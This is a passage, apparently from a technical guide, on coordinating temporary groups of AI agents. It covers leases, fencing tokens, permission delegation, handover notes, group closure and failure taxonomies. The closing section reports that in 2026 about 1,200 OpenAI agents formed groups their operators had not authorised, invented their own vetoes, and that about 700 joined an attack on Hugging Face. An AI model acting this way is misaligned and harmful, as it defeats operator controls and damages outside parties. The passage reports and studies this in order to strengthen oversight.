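The last condition failed for every model tested. The gap was about 0.08, so the error margin had to be below 0.04. The researchers estimated the margin at 0.14 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama. The condition on total value can also fail, as when R joins P and Q.

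Without these conditions, a Nash-stable partition may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25, but together they receive about 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore always gains by joining the strong one, which always gains by leaving.

For more realistic conditions, the paper gives a lower bound of 35% on the chance of stability. This bound assumes that the agents decide independently, and it uses a factor of 0.90 that the researchers estimated from their own episodes. The theory guarantees only about 0.38 for that factor, which would lower the bound to roughly 15%.

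A more serious problem is that "stable" here means that the agents stopped asking to move, which they can do in a group that is bad for them. The 73.2% measures how often this happened. The paper's formula for each agent's share of a group's value, applied to the six agents' measured abilities, gives every agent its highest share when it works alone. The first GPT-4 agent gets 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. In an episode that the paper presents as a success, this agent left its group of one to join two others, which by the formula cut its share to about 0.04.

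The paper attributes stability mainly to consistency. In its data, however, the methods that made agents more consistent also made them judge groups more accurately, and the two rose together too closely for the analysis to separate their effects. It is still useful to ask each agent the same question several times before letting agents choose their groups, to see whether its answer changes.

### Free-riding

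The number of points in a group also depends on how much its members contribute. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, modelled agents that each have a fixed amount of effort, e, and decide how much of it, x, to put into a team. In his main example the team's output is the square of its total effort, so agents produce more together than apart. Each agent values both its reward and the effort it keeps for itself:

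U = reward^θ × (e − x)^(1 − θ)

The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on the reward.

An agent gains less by contributing when the others contribute more. Suppose every agent has 100 units of effort and θ is 0.5. An agent working alone puts in 67 units. In a team of ten where rewards are proportional to effort, each puts in 52. If the team shares half the output equally and the rest in proportion to effort, each puts in 39. All ten would do better if everyone put in 67, but then any one could gain by cutting back.

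Axtell found that a team with purely proportional rewards settles at a steady level of effort whatever its size. When part of the reward is shared equally, each team has a maximum stable size, above which members keep overcorrecting for one another. For example, suppose each member of a team of ten cuts its effort by 0.12 units for every unit the others add. If all ten add one unit, each sees nine extra units and cuts 1.08. This correction is larger than the original change, and the next one is larger still.

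Axtell also simulated a million agents that could change teams. At random moments, an agent reconsidered its effort and compared its team with another picked at random. Successful teams attracted members until they grew past their stable size, and no team was permanently stable. Yet the distribution of team sizes and lifetimes stayed steady. In a swarm with open entry, the number of groups could therefore stay steady while their members constantly change.

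This kind of free-riding requires a reason to hold back effort. An AI agent may not have one, but training can supply it. The K2.5 technical report describes a reward for using fewer tokens, and an agent that learned from such a reward while sharing credit for a group's result would face a trade-off like the one in Axtell's model. The model doesn't show that current agents hold back effort, but it does give operators a reason to score each agent's contribution where they can measure it and to keep groups small where they can't.

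### What to fix when a group forms

Whichever method chooses the members, the software should write a formation record before any of them gets access to live data. A record for the conversion group in the billing example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Copy all billing records to the new database in batches, and check that the number of records in each batch matches |
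| Members | Five instance identifiers, the model each one runs, when each joined, and any other groups it belongs to |
| Permissions | Read the old database and write to the new one; delete from neither |
| Owner | The engineer who started the migration, by name |
| End date | Friday at 18:00, when the group's database account expires |

A sub-group's purpose should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the group has finished. "Help with the migration" would cover almost anything, including the nightly job that kept running after the accountant found the missing records.

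The member list should use an identifier for each instance, since several agents can share one role name. It should also record who can admit new members, and the software should add a line whenever a member joins or leaves. In one case, listing each member's other groups would have shown that an agent was about to approve a migration whose rules it had helped write.

The record should list the permissions the software actually granted, because an orchestrator's description of a role may not match the tools the role received. The owner has to be a person with the authority to stop the group. An orchestrator can coordinate the work, but it may no longer be running when someone asks about that work.

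The end date makes somebody decide whether the group should continue. If the conversion is late, the engineer can extend the date and record the reason. When software forms a group without asking, as Claude Code can, it could fill in the record itself, naming the user as owner and setting an end date a few hours away.

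## Sharing work, handing it over and closing a group

Once a group is running, its members can undo one another's work. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw three kinds of conflict in the programming teams that chose their own tasks. Sometimes two agents edited the same file at once, and one silently overwrote the other's changes. Sometimes an agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round. Agents also started on functions before the functions they depended on existed. When a program assigned the tasks in advance, teams avoided these conflicts.

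### Keeping agents from overwriting one another

The simplest protection is to give each item one writer. In the billing job, each batch would belong to one agent in the conversion group, and one agent in the mapping group would make every change to the mapping file. The software has to refuse writes from any other agent, because agents often ignore instructions to keep to their own files. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried such instructions with four programming agents in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*. Together, the four agents passed an average of 65.4% of the tests, about the same as a single agent (66.4%).

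Some items need edits from several agents. An agent can lock a file before reading it and release the lock after writing, while the others wait. A language model may take minutes to produce an edit, so the total wait can be long. Giving every agent its own copy avoids the waiting but, according to *CodeCRDT* (2025), postpones conflicts to the final merge, when they take more work to resolve.

STORM, the system that Liu and colleagues built, uses version numbers instead. All the agents work on the same files, and a file's version number rises by one with every accepted change. The software also records which version of each file an agent has read. It accepts a change only if

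version read = current version, for every file the agent has read

Suppose a conversion agent writes a script based on version 7 of the mapping file. Meanwhile, another agent corrects the file's rule for dates, creating version 8. The software rejects the script and reports which file has changed, so that the conversion agent can reread it and try again. A lock on the script would not have caught the problem, because no other agent touched the script. After a rejection, the software briefly reserves the file the agent was trying to change, since otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's edits.

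Liu and colleagues tested STORM on sixteen software libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, against 63.8% for teams that worked in separate copies. STORM also beat separate copies with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but with those two models a single agent averaged slightly higher than the STORM team. The teams also had more computing, with up to 80 steps for each of four engineers and 50 for their manager, against 100 for the single agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for version checks than for using a team.

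Version numbers can't detect changes that contradict each other in meaning. If one agent stores amounts in cents and another writes a report that expects euros, and neither has read the other's file, the software accepts both changes. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a workspace that merges simultaneous edits automatically, so every copy of a file ends up identical, but the merged file can still contain two conflicting rules for the same field. Someone therefore has to check the combined result. In STORM, a manager agent reviews the changes and runs the tests, and only the manager can add changes to the final version.

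With live records, it is safer to settle conflicts before any shared data changes. *ATM* (2026) proposes checking what each agent intends to write. The software then decides which writes can run in parallel, which must run one at a time and which to block.

### Quorums and silence

Some decisions need more than one member to agree. A quorum is the smallest number of members whose agreement counts as the group's decision. In a group of n members with a quorum of q, any two sets of q members share at least 2q − n members. With five members and a quorum of three, they share at least one, so the group can't approve two contradictory mapping files unless somebody votes for both.

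This can happen by accident. Kleppmann (2016) describes a lock that a program holds once three of five servers have granted it. The first program gets the lock from servers A, B and C. Then the clock on C jumps forward, so C treats the lock as expired and grants it to a second program, which also gets it from D and E. Both programs now have a majority. An agent could make the same mistake if its earlier vote had dropped out of its context window. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a system for supercomputers that guards against this by having each voting program record its vote before signing it, so the program can't sign a contradictory one after a crash.

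The software should also calculate majorities from the full membership list. If a network fault splits a group of five into three and two, and each side counts only the members it can reach, both sides can get a majority.

In the billing company's approval group, any three of the four members could form a quorum. But one member had helped write the mapping rules, so its vote shouldn't count, and the other three would all have to agree. Because the members are copies of one model, they may also overlook the same things. A program that counted the records in each batch would have been a better check than a fourth vote.

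A group also needs a rule for what to do when an agent doesn't answer. The agent may have no objection, may be busy or may have stopped running. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face made up their own holds and vetoes, but it is better to set the rule in advance and let it depend on the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests treating finished work as accepted unless somebody challenges it within a set period, but requiring explicit confirmation for irreversible actions. The billing company could accept a copied batch if nobody objects within an hour, because it can delete a bad copy, but it would need the engineer's approval before deleting the old records, however long that took.

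Accepting work unless a reviewer objects fails if the reviewers have gone. If the approval group disbands at noon and the objection period ends at one o'clock, nobody is left to object in the last hour. The software should start the objection period only when a reviewer confirms that it has received the work.

### Leases and heartbeats

An agent that crashes while holding a lock can block the others indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) proposed permissions with a time limit, called leases, for computers that keep local copies of shared files. If a machine stops or loses contact, the others are delayed but their data stays correct. A holder that needs more time renews its lease, usually by sending a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals.

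Suppose an agent takes a 10-minute lease on batch 31 at minute 0 and renews it every 2 minutes. The renewal at minute 2 extends the lease to minute 12, but the agent dies at minute 3, so the renewal due at minute 4 never arrives. The program that grants leases could report a problem then, but the network might be slow and the agent might still be copying records. The lease lapses at minute 12, and another agent can then take the batch, which no agent has worked on for nine minutes.

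This assumes that both sides measure time the same way. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, the holder counts its lease from when it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, so it always gives up the lease before anyone else can take over. With a 30-second margin, the billing agent would have to stop at 11 minutes 30 seconds.

A 4-minute lease would let another agent take over sooner, but it would cause more trouble if the agent holding it is alive and busy. For example, the agent might start a 15-minute tool call just after renewing at minute 2 and be unable to send heartbeats until the call ends at minute 17.

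| | 10-minute lease | 4-minute lease |
|---|---|---|
| Agent dies at minute 3: another can take over | Minute 12 | Minute 6 |
| Time when nobody works on the batch | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Heartbeats in a row that can get lost safely | 3 | 0 |
| Agent makes a 15-minute call: lease lapses | Minute 12 | Minute 6 |
| Time when two agents may work on the batch | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The shorter lease also interrupts every call that takes between 4 and 10 minutes, which the longer lease would have covered. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports a similar problem with write locks that lasted 30 seconds by default. If a lock expired before the model finished generating its text, the system reversed valid changes.

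An agent can still write after its lease lapses. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the program can stall between the check and the write, and the network can delay the write. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub that delayed network traffic for about 90 seconds. His solution is a fencing token, a number that rises every time somebody acquires the lease. Each agent sends its number with every write. If the first agent has 33 and the second has 34, the database rejects any write numbered 33 once it has processed one numbered 34. The second agent should therefore make a small write as soon as it takes over.

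*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents under the heading "A lease is not write authority". An agent with a current number is only entitled to have its work checked.

Fencing protects the records, but the batch may still never get done. If every agent needs 15 minutes for the call, each loses its 10-minute lease before finishing. The number rises with each new holder, so the database rejects every result. An agent could avoid this by asking for a 20-minute lease before the call or by dividing the batch into smaller calls. A separate program could also send heartbeats during the call, but it has to check that the call is making progress, or a stalled call will hold the lease forever. *LeaseGuard* (2026) suggests similar remedies, including a grace period that depends on the holder's health.

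Fencing can't recall an email or a payment. Jarmak recommends that before an agent acts on an outside system, it record the planned action and an identifier for it. If the agent fails, its successor can repeat the request with the same identifier, and the outside system can return the earlier result without acting twice. If the outside system can't do this, somebody has to find out whether the first request went through before anyone retries.

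### Permissions in a chain of delegation

In the billing job, the engineer gives permissions to the orchestrator, which gives some of them to the conversion group. A member of that group may then start a helper. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs, which they call privilege attenuation. Each agent in the chain can narrow the permissions it received but can't widen them.

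| Link | Permissions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to orchestrator | Read the old database, write to the new one, create groups | Friday 20:00 |
| Orchestrator to conversion group | Read the old database, write to the new one | Friday 18:00 |
| Conversion agent to helper | Read batch 31 in the old database | Thursday 15:00 |

The engineer can then read the first row and know that no agent further down can delete the old records, however many groups the orchestrator creates. If any link could widen its permissions, the first row would no longer guarantee this, and an error by the helper or a malicious instruction in a file it reads could do far more damage.

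South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain how to connect such permissions to a person. The user signs a digital credential, called a delegation token, that identifies the user and the agent and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A service checks the token before giving the agent access. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that every holder can restrict further. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can stop later holders from expanding the permissions, but a model may still choose how much to grant initially, and it can choose badly.

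South and colleagues argue that the database or service itself should enforce the limits, because a model can misread an instruction in plain English or be tricked by a malicious one. In one example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data in ordinary language. The accounting agent replies with a precise list of the access it thinks it has, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent approves the list, and the software logs it. Requests that the policy neither allows nor forbids can go to a person, though South and colleagues warn that people who get too many start approving them without looking.

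Limiting the authority each agent passes on doesn't limit the total the agents can use together. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user lets an agent trade up to $50,000 in a set period. If the agent gave three helpers the same limit, each could stay within it while together they traded $150,000. The software needs to keep one running total for the whole chain of agents.

Tomašev and colleagues want a revoked permission to become invalid all the way down the chain, but this is more complicated when an agent belongs to more than one group. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path of authorisation remains. When the mapping group closes, the agent that also belongs to the approval group should keep the access it needs there, so closing a group doesn't prove that its members have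 lost their access.

### The handover note

A handover note should let the recipient continue without the sender's transcript. *HearthNet* (2026), which describes agents that run smart homes, has a useful way to sort a failed agent's tasks. The system uses a log to classify them as confirmed, in flight or blocked. Tasks in flight go to another agent only if it has the necessary abilities and receives a new lease.

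Suppose the billing company had 200,000 records in 50 batches of 4,000, and batch 31 failed. The conversion group's note to the approval group might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Copy all 50 batches to the new database |
| Confirmed | 49 batches, with a link to the record counts for each |
| In flight | Batch 31, which failed at 14:10; one member is retrying it, and the entry gives the operation's identifier |
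| Blocked | Nothing |
| Basis | Version 8 of the mapping file |
| Doubts | 212 records had no payment date, so the group left that field empty |
| Promises | Report the result of batch 31 to the approval group by 16:00 |
| Permissions needed | Read access to both databases, which the orchestrator must grant separately |
| Responsible until accepted | The conversion group, with the engineer as owner |

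The note shouldn't contain passwords, because anyone who read it could then bypass the chain of permissions. The recipient should also check the note's claims. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's own report can only mark its work as ready for checking, and the work is complete only when independent evidence confirms it. Here the approval group would count the records again.

The sender remains responsible until the recipient accepts the handover, and silence doesn't count as acceptance. Once the recipient accepts, the software gives it a new lease and ends the sender's. An agent that stops unexpectedly can't write a handover note, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents regularly save their partial work to shared storage.

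### Closing the group

The owner, or software outside the group, should run the closing procedure, since members may stop before it is complete. The order of the steps matters because revoking permissions first would interrupt unfinished work. The group stops accepting new tasks and then goes through six steps.

1. Reassign open tasks. Every task must be complete, cancelled or accepted by a new owner. The conversion group couldn't close until batch 31 had arrived or somebody else had taken it on.

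2. Settle promises to other groups. The group keeps each promise, transfers it with the other group's agreement or tells the other group that it won't keep it. The approval group would then have known whether to wait for the retry before signing off.

3. Stop background processes. The software lists every scheduled job, open terminal and running program that members started. The nightly job that removes duplicates either stops or gets a new owner who understands what it deletes.

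4. Revoke permissions. The company closes the conversion group's database account and tries to log in to make sure it no longer works. It also checks the permissions that members passed to helpers and those that shared members hold through other groups.

5. Keep or delete memory. The company keeps the member list, transcripts, handover notes and mapping file for a set period, since investigators may need them. It deletes temporary copies of customers' bills, which would otherwise be a privacy risk.

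6. Name a recipient for later questions. This can be the group's owner, in this case the engineer, with a deputy for absences. The accountant who found the 4,000 missing records would then have known whom to ask, and the engineer could have looked up batch 31.

Some groups end without closing, for example when the orchestrator crashes or the budget runs out. Tasks with leases then become available again and permissions with an expiry date lapse, but scheduled jobs and promises usually have no time limit. The nightly job could check each time it starts whether the group still has an open record, and stop if it doesn't. If the group's end date passes without a completed closing record, the software should alert the owner and list the unsettled promises.

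## Coordination failures and their symptoms

Agents working towards the same goal may still duplicate work, undo each other's changes or agree on a wrong answer. Collusion between agents against their operators is a separate problem and needs different tests. Accidental failures usually leave visible signs, so an operator who knows what to look for can often find them before the group dissolves.

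### A taxonomy from 2025

Much of the later research builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven systems in which several agents wrote software, solved mathematics problems or used apps such as Gmail. Annotators first read more than 150 transcripts from five of the systems, noted what went wrong, and sorted their notes into types without starting from a list of expected failures. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on them.

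Three annotators then labelled the same transcripts separately. Their agreement was weak at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After they split, merged and reworded the types, kappa rose to 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled further transcripts, had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts.

| Category | Share of failures | Types |
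|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Checking | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

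These shares come from the April 2025 version, which covered about 200 transcripts. The published version covers more than 1,600 transcripts and keeps the 14 types.

The shares show how common each failure was among those the team found, but not how often a system fails. Six of the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but most were given different tests, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The systems ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation, so the rates are also a poor guide to current systems.

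Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not remove all 14 types of failure, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. They tried clearer roles and a different structure, and reported a gain of 15.6% for ChatDev, a simulated software company. Some failures remained, so they concluded that simple fixes were not enough.

Some failures can't be found by testing agents one at a time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop where one agent predicts a surge in demand for retro game consoles, a second orders a large stock at the current price, and a third raises the price by 250%. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they leave the shop with a warehouse of consoles that nobody will buy.

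### Failure rates on newer models

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance models lose when they have to share information. They used 32 tasks, such as finding a path or solving a scheduling puzzle, that a single model could usually solve alone. They gave half the information to each of two copies of the model, so neither could find the answer without the other. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's.

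Across eleven models, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo success when working in teams. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the strongest, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still lost some. This partly supports Cemri and colleagues' prediction. Since the single agent had all the information from the start, the experiment measures how much success drops when that information is split among agents, and doesn't show whether a team is worth having.

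Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested newer models on programming. They wrote 155 pairs of requests, each simulating two developers who ask their own agents to change the same software. In the 85 contradictory pairs, both changes affected the same code and clashed unless somebody designed a joint solution. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two agents had to agree on how their parts would connect. Otherwise, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

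| Model | Type of pair | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory | 62% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Complementary | 86% | 57% |
| Open-weight models (average) | Contradictory | 60% | 19% |
| Open-weight models (average) | Complementary | 72% | 53% |

Telling each agent that another existed didn't help significantly. A message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and used extra tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Agents that took turns succeeded on about half the pairs.

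The researchers chose pairs that need coordination. They kept a contradictory pair only if simply combining two correct solutions failed, and a complementary pair only if neither agent's solution passed the joint test alone. The table therefore shows how agents handle difficult cases but gives little evidence of how they handle typical work.

### Duplicated, conflicting and outdated work

Two agents duplicate work when neither can see that the other has claimed a task. The signs are two completion reports for one task, or rising token use while the number of finished tasks stays flat. In the billing job, if two agents both copied batch 12, the new database would have 4,000 extra records.

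The first remedy is a shared log where agents claim a task before starting it. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, reports that such a log cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to 0%, and that useful output more than tripled. Sarkar built the tool he tested, so an independent trial would be useful.

Conflicting edits show up as rejected writes, failed merges or changes that disappear. Single writers and version checks prevent more of these conflicts than warnings do. According to *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), by the time a warning about an overlapping edit arrives, the other agent has often already written the conflicting code. The paper proposes preventing conflicts before the agents start. Each task declares which files it will touch, tasks that run at the same time get separate files, and a change that others depend on is merged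 first. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested a similar check before each write on 30 pairs of features. On the pairs labelled as conflicting, agents with a cautious check were as reliable as agents working one after another.

Stale information causes a less visible kind of conflict, in which an agent acts on something that has changed since the agent read it. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a price service in which one agent adds a cache, a temporary copy that makes lookups faster, and changes the existing update function to clear the cached price whenever it sets a new one. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Both changes pass their tests and merge without a conflict. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100 because the function doesn't clear the cache.

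The typical sign is work that passes its own tests but fails when combined with another change. Xia and colleagues built 36 such cases from real functions in Django, a widely used web framework, and GPT-5.5 failed this way in 105 of 108 runs. A short message describing the other change fixed 89 of the 108. That message described a finished change completely and accurately, so this result is the best a notification could achieve. Agents in a running swarm may have only a plan or a half-finished draft to share.

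Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary work. When Xia and colleagues used 417 pairs of real changes to Django, only one of 834 runs had the problem. Those changes had already been through human review, which may have removed most clashes.

### Work without an owner, lost instructions and circular delegation

A task loses its owner when the agent responsible stops or its group closes before the task is finished. Other agents leave the task alone because the board still lists an owner. In the billing job, the approval group was relying on a retry, but no agent was left to make it. The symptom is a task marked as in progress whose owner isn't on the current list of running agents. Leases automatically make such tasks available again. Where tasks have no leases, software can check the board against the list of running agents every few minutes and alert a named person to any mismatch.

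The 14 types do not include abandoned tasks, perhaps because the systems they were drawn from mostly had fixed roles. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, warns that deployed systems may have further failures in tracking the state of a task, in lasting memory and in work on shared files. There is therefore little evidence on abandoned tasks, although the remedy takes little effort.

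Instructions get lost because every brief summarizes an earlier one. An engineer may write "copy the records, and keep the old ones until I approve", while the conversion group receives "complete the migration and tidy up". Agents can also interpret the same word differently. Reid and colleagues describe an agent managing a power grid that reports a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A public relations agent takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation.

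A result that satisfies the last brief but breaks the original request is the sign of a lost instruction. A good first remedy is to copy the original limits word for word into every brief and have each recipient restate them before it starts. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that written roles and procedures reduce design failures, but that misalignment between agents persists.

In circular delegation, agent A passes a task to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it back to A. Each transfer can look reasonable to the sender, especially if it sees only the latest message. The symptoms are that a task returns to an agent that has already had it, and that messages and costs grow while no files change. Each task should carry a list of everyone who has held it and a limit on transfers. An agent should return a task to an earlier holder only with new information, such as a failed test, and a task that reaches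 the limit should go to a person.

Little evidence shows how common these circles are. Reid and colleagues list conversational loops among communication failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries, but a single agent can get stuck in either.

### Conformity and premature agreement

One confident message can sway a whole group. Reid and colleagues describe a panel of agents planning how to sell a new product. An early speaker argues for social media, the others agree, and none raises trade shows or business partnerships. Each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the next, even if none of them was confident at first. This can also happen in a vote if agents see earlier votes.

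If a group converges soon after one message, without any new evidence, that is a sign that agents are copying one another's answers. It is healthy for agents to change their minds because someone pointed out a fact, so anyone reading the conversation has to check what came before the change. The simplest remedy for copying is to collect each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers.

Premature agreement that a job is done has a similar origin. Sun and colleagues found four steps that failed conversations tended to miss:

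1. Every claim should come from information that one of the agents actually has.
2. The agents should ask each other for the facts they lack.
3. They should write down the combined facts before choosing an answer.
4. The agent that receives the answer should work it out again before accepting it.

Most failed conversations missed at least two of the steps. Missing the third step was the best single predictor of the loss. Adding one instruction for each step to the agents' prompts closed much of the gap, but not all.

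An operator can spot premature agreement by looking for completion messages that contain no calculation, test result or count. As with a handover, the job should be considered finished only if independent evidence confirms it. In the billing job, that evidence would be a count of 200,000 records in both databases.

### The arithmetic of handovers

Failures in handovers accumulate, as they do across the parts of a divided job. Suppose a job needs 30 handovers, each has a 98% chance of going right, and one bad handover spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 go right is

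0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

If a check after each handover catches 80% of errors and somebody corrects them, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that all 30 handovers go right rises to 0.996^30 ≈ 0.89. The next table shows this chance for jobs of different lengths.

| Handovers | No check | Check catches 40% | Check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 89% | 96% |
| 30 | 55% | 70% | 89% |
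| 100 | 13% | 30% | 67% |

For a job with 30 handovers to succeed 95% of the time, a check would have to catch more than 91% of errors. It may be easier to redesign the job to need only ten handovers.

The 98% is an assumption, and the real figure will vary between swarms. An operator can estimate it by comparing a sample of handover notes with the senders' transcripts. Some errors do little harm, which makes the table too pessimistic, but others do more harm as they pass down the chain. Reid and colleagues describe a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K" units on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A check on the forecast would have taken little effort, whereas a check at the end would have come after the orders had gone out.

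### Why copies of one model fail together

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one error doesn't make another more likely. Copies of one model break this assumption because they had the same training, so an ambiguous instruction or misleading chart that confuses one copy will often confuse the rest. Talking to one another can make their errors even more alike. Asking for separate answers protects against conformity, but copies with the same weakness will still give the same wrong answer.

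The effect depends on whether the job needs every agent to be right or only one of them. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, illustrate this with two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The job fails if either judgement is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| The job fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |

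The first row resembles a chain of handovers. Shared errors cluster in the same runs, which leaves more runs without errors, so the 55% may be too pessimistic for copies. The second row resembles a check, which helps only when the checker is right about something the first agent got wrong. With fully shared errors, that never happens. If a checking agent shares half of the errors it is looking for and catches 80% of the rest, it catches 40% overall, and the chance of 30 good handovers is 70% instead of 89%.

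Using a better model doesn't stop copies of it from making the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater measured how often three copies of a model misjudged the same teammate in cooperative tasks. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. All three copies were wrong 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Opus 5.5, whereas independent errors would have given 3.4% and 0.15%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini. These tasks involve guessing what a teammate intends, and the figures could differ for counting records or checking code.

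Adding more copies soon stops helping. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for agents that each estimate the same quantity. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, m agents are worth as much as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Giving the copies different roles only sometimes makes their errors more independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents in three roles debated whether claims were supported by evidence. The correlation between the advocate's and the domain expert's errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across six sets of questions. The correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors was lower on some sets (0.29 on one) but reached 0.98 on another. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that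 errors were often more correlated when agents debated or worked in chains than when they answered separately.

Mixing models is better than using copies of one model, but models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or shared a developer or design. The most independent checks use a different method, such as a program that counts records or a person who looks at the original documents.

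### What changing membership adds

Any team can have most of these failures. Two agents can overwrite each other's work without anybody joining or leaving, and a fixed pair can agree too early. Work without an owner is the failure most closely tied to temporary groups, although a crash can cause it in a fixed team too. Changing membership also makes the others more likely or harder to notice:

| Failure | What changing membership adds |
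|---|---|
| Duplicated work | A new group repeats what a closed group did but didn't record |
| Conflicting edits | A new member doesn't know about an informal agreement to leave a file alone |
| Stale information | A member starts from a summary written before the latest change |
| Lost instructions | Each replacement adds another handover |
| Work without an owner | Nobody from the old group remains to notice the open task |
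| Circular delegation | A task returns to the same agents under a new group name, so a rule that looks at group names misses it |
| Conformity | A newcomer sees the group's conclusion without the evidence behind it |
| Premature agreement | An agent with an objection leaves before the group has answered it |

This table is inferred from how the failures work. The main experiments on newer models used fixed pairs, so their rates aren't reliable estimates for a swarm whose groups change every hour. New members could also help in some cases, for example by questioning a conclusion the group had stopped examining.

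### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences. The billing company could apply them like this:

1. In a simulation, the agents move invented records. The company stops one agent in the middle of a batch, delays messages, adds a member late and closes a group with a task still open.
2. In a sandbox, the agents work on an isolated copy of the real database, with realistic limits on time and access.
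3. In a pilot, they move one month of real bills while people check every batch.
4. In full use, software watches for the signs of known failures, and staff have a way to report new ones.

The agents in a simulation should have the same model, prompts and tools as those in the real system, because small changes in wording can alter how a group behaves. The company should also vary the number of agents, since a problem may appear only when the group exceeds a certain size, and run new tests for each new version of the model.

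Each test needs many repetitions because the same group can act differently each time. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Reid and colleagues suggest provoking rare failures instead of waiting for them, and multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor that reflects how much the simulation differs from real use. If 2% of simulated migrations lose records and the factor is three, the company should plan for 6%.

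A pilot can make a group of agents look better than it is, because the people watching it closely may resolve conflicts that the agents would otherwise have to handle. The company should therefore record each human intervention during the pilot as a failure of the group, then gradually reduce supervision and see whether more records are lost or duplicated.

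## Groups nobody authorised: the OpenAI agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed groups even though the company had set them up to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. AI agents did much of the reading for them, so many of the figures below are estimates.

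### One agent's request for help

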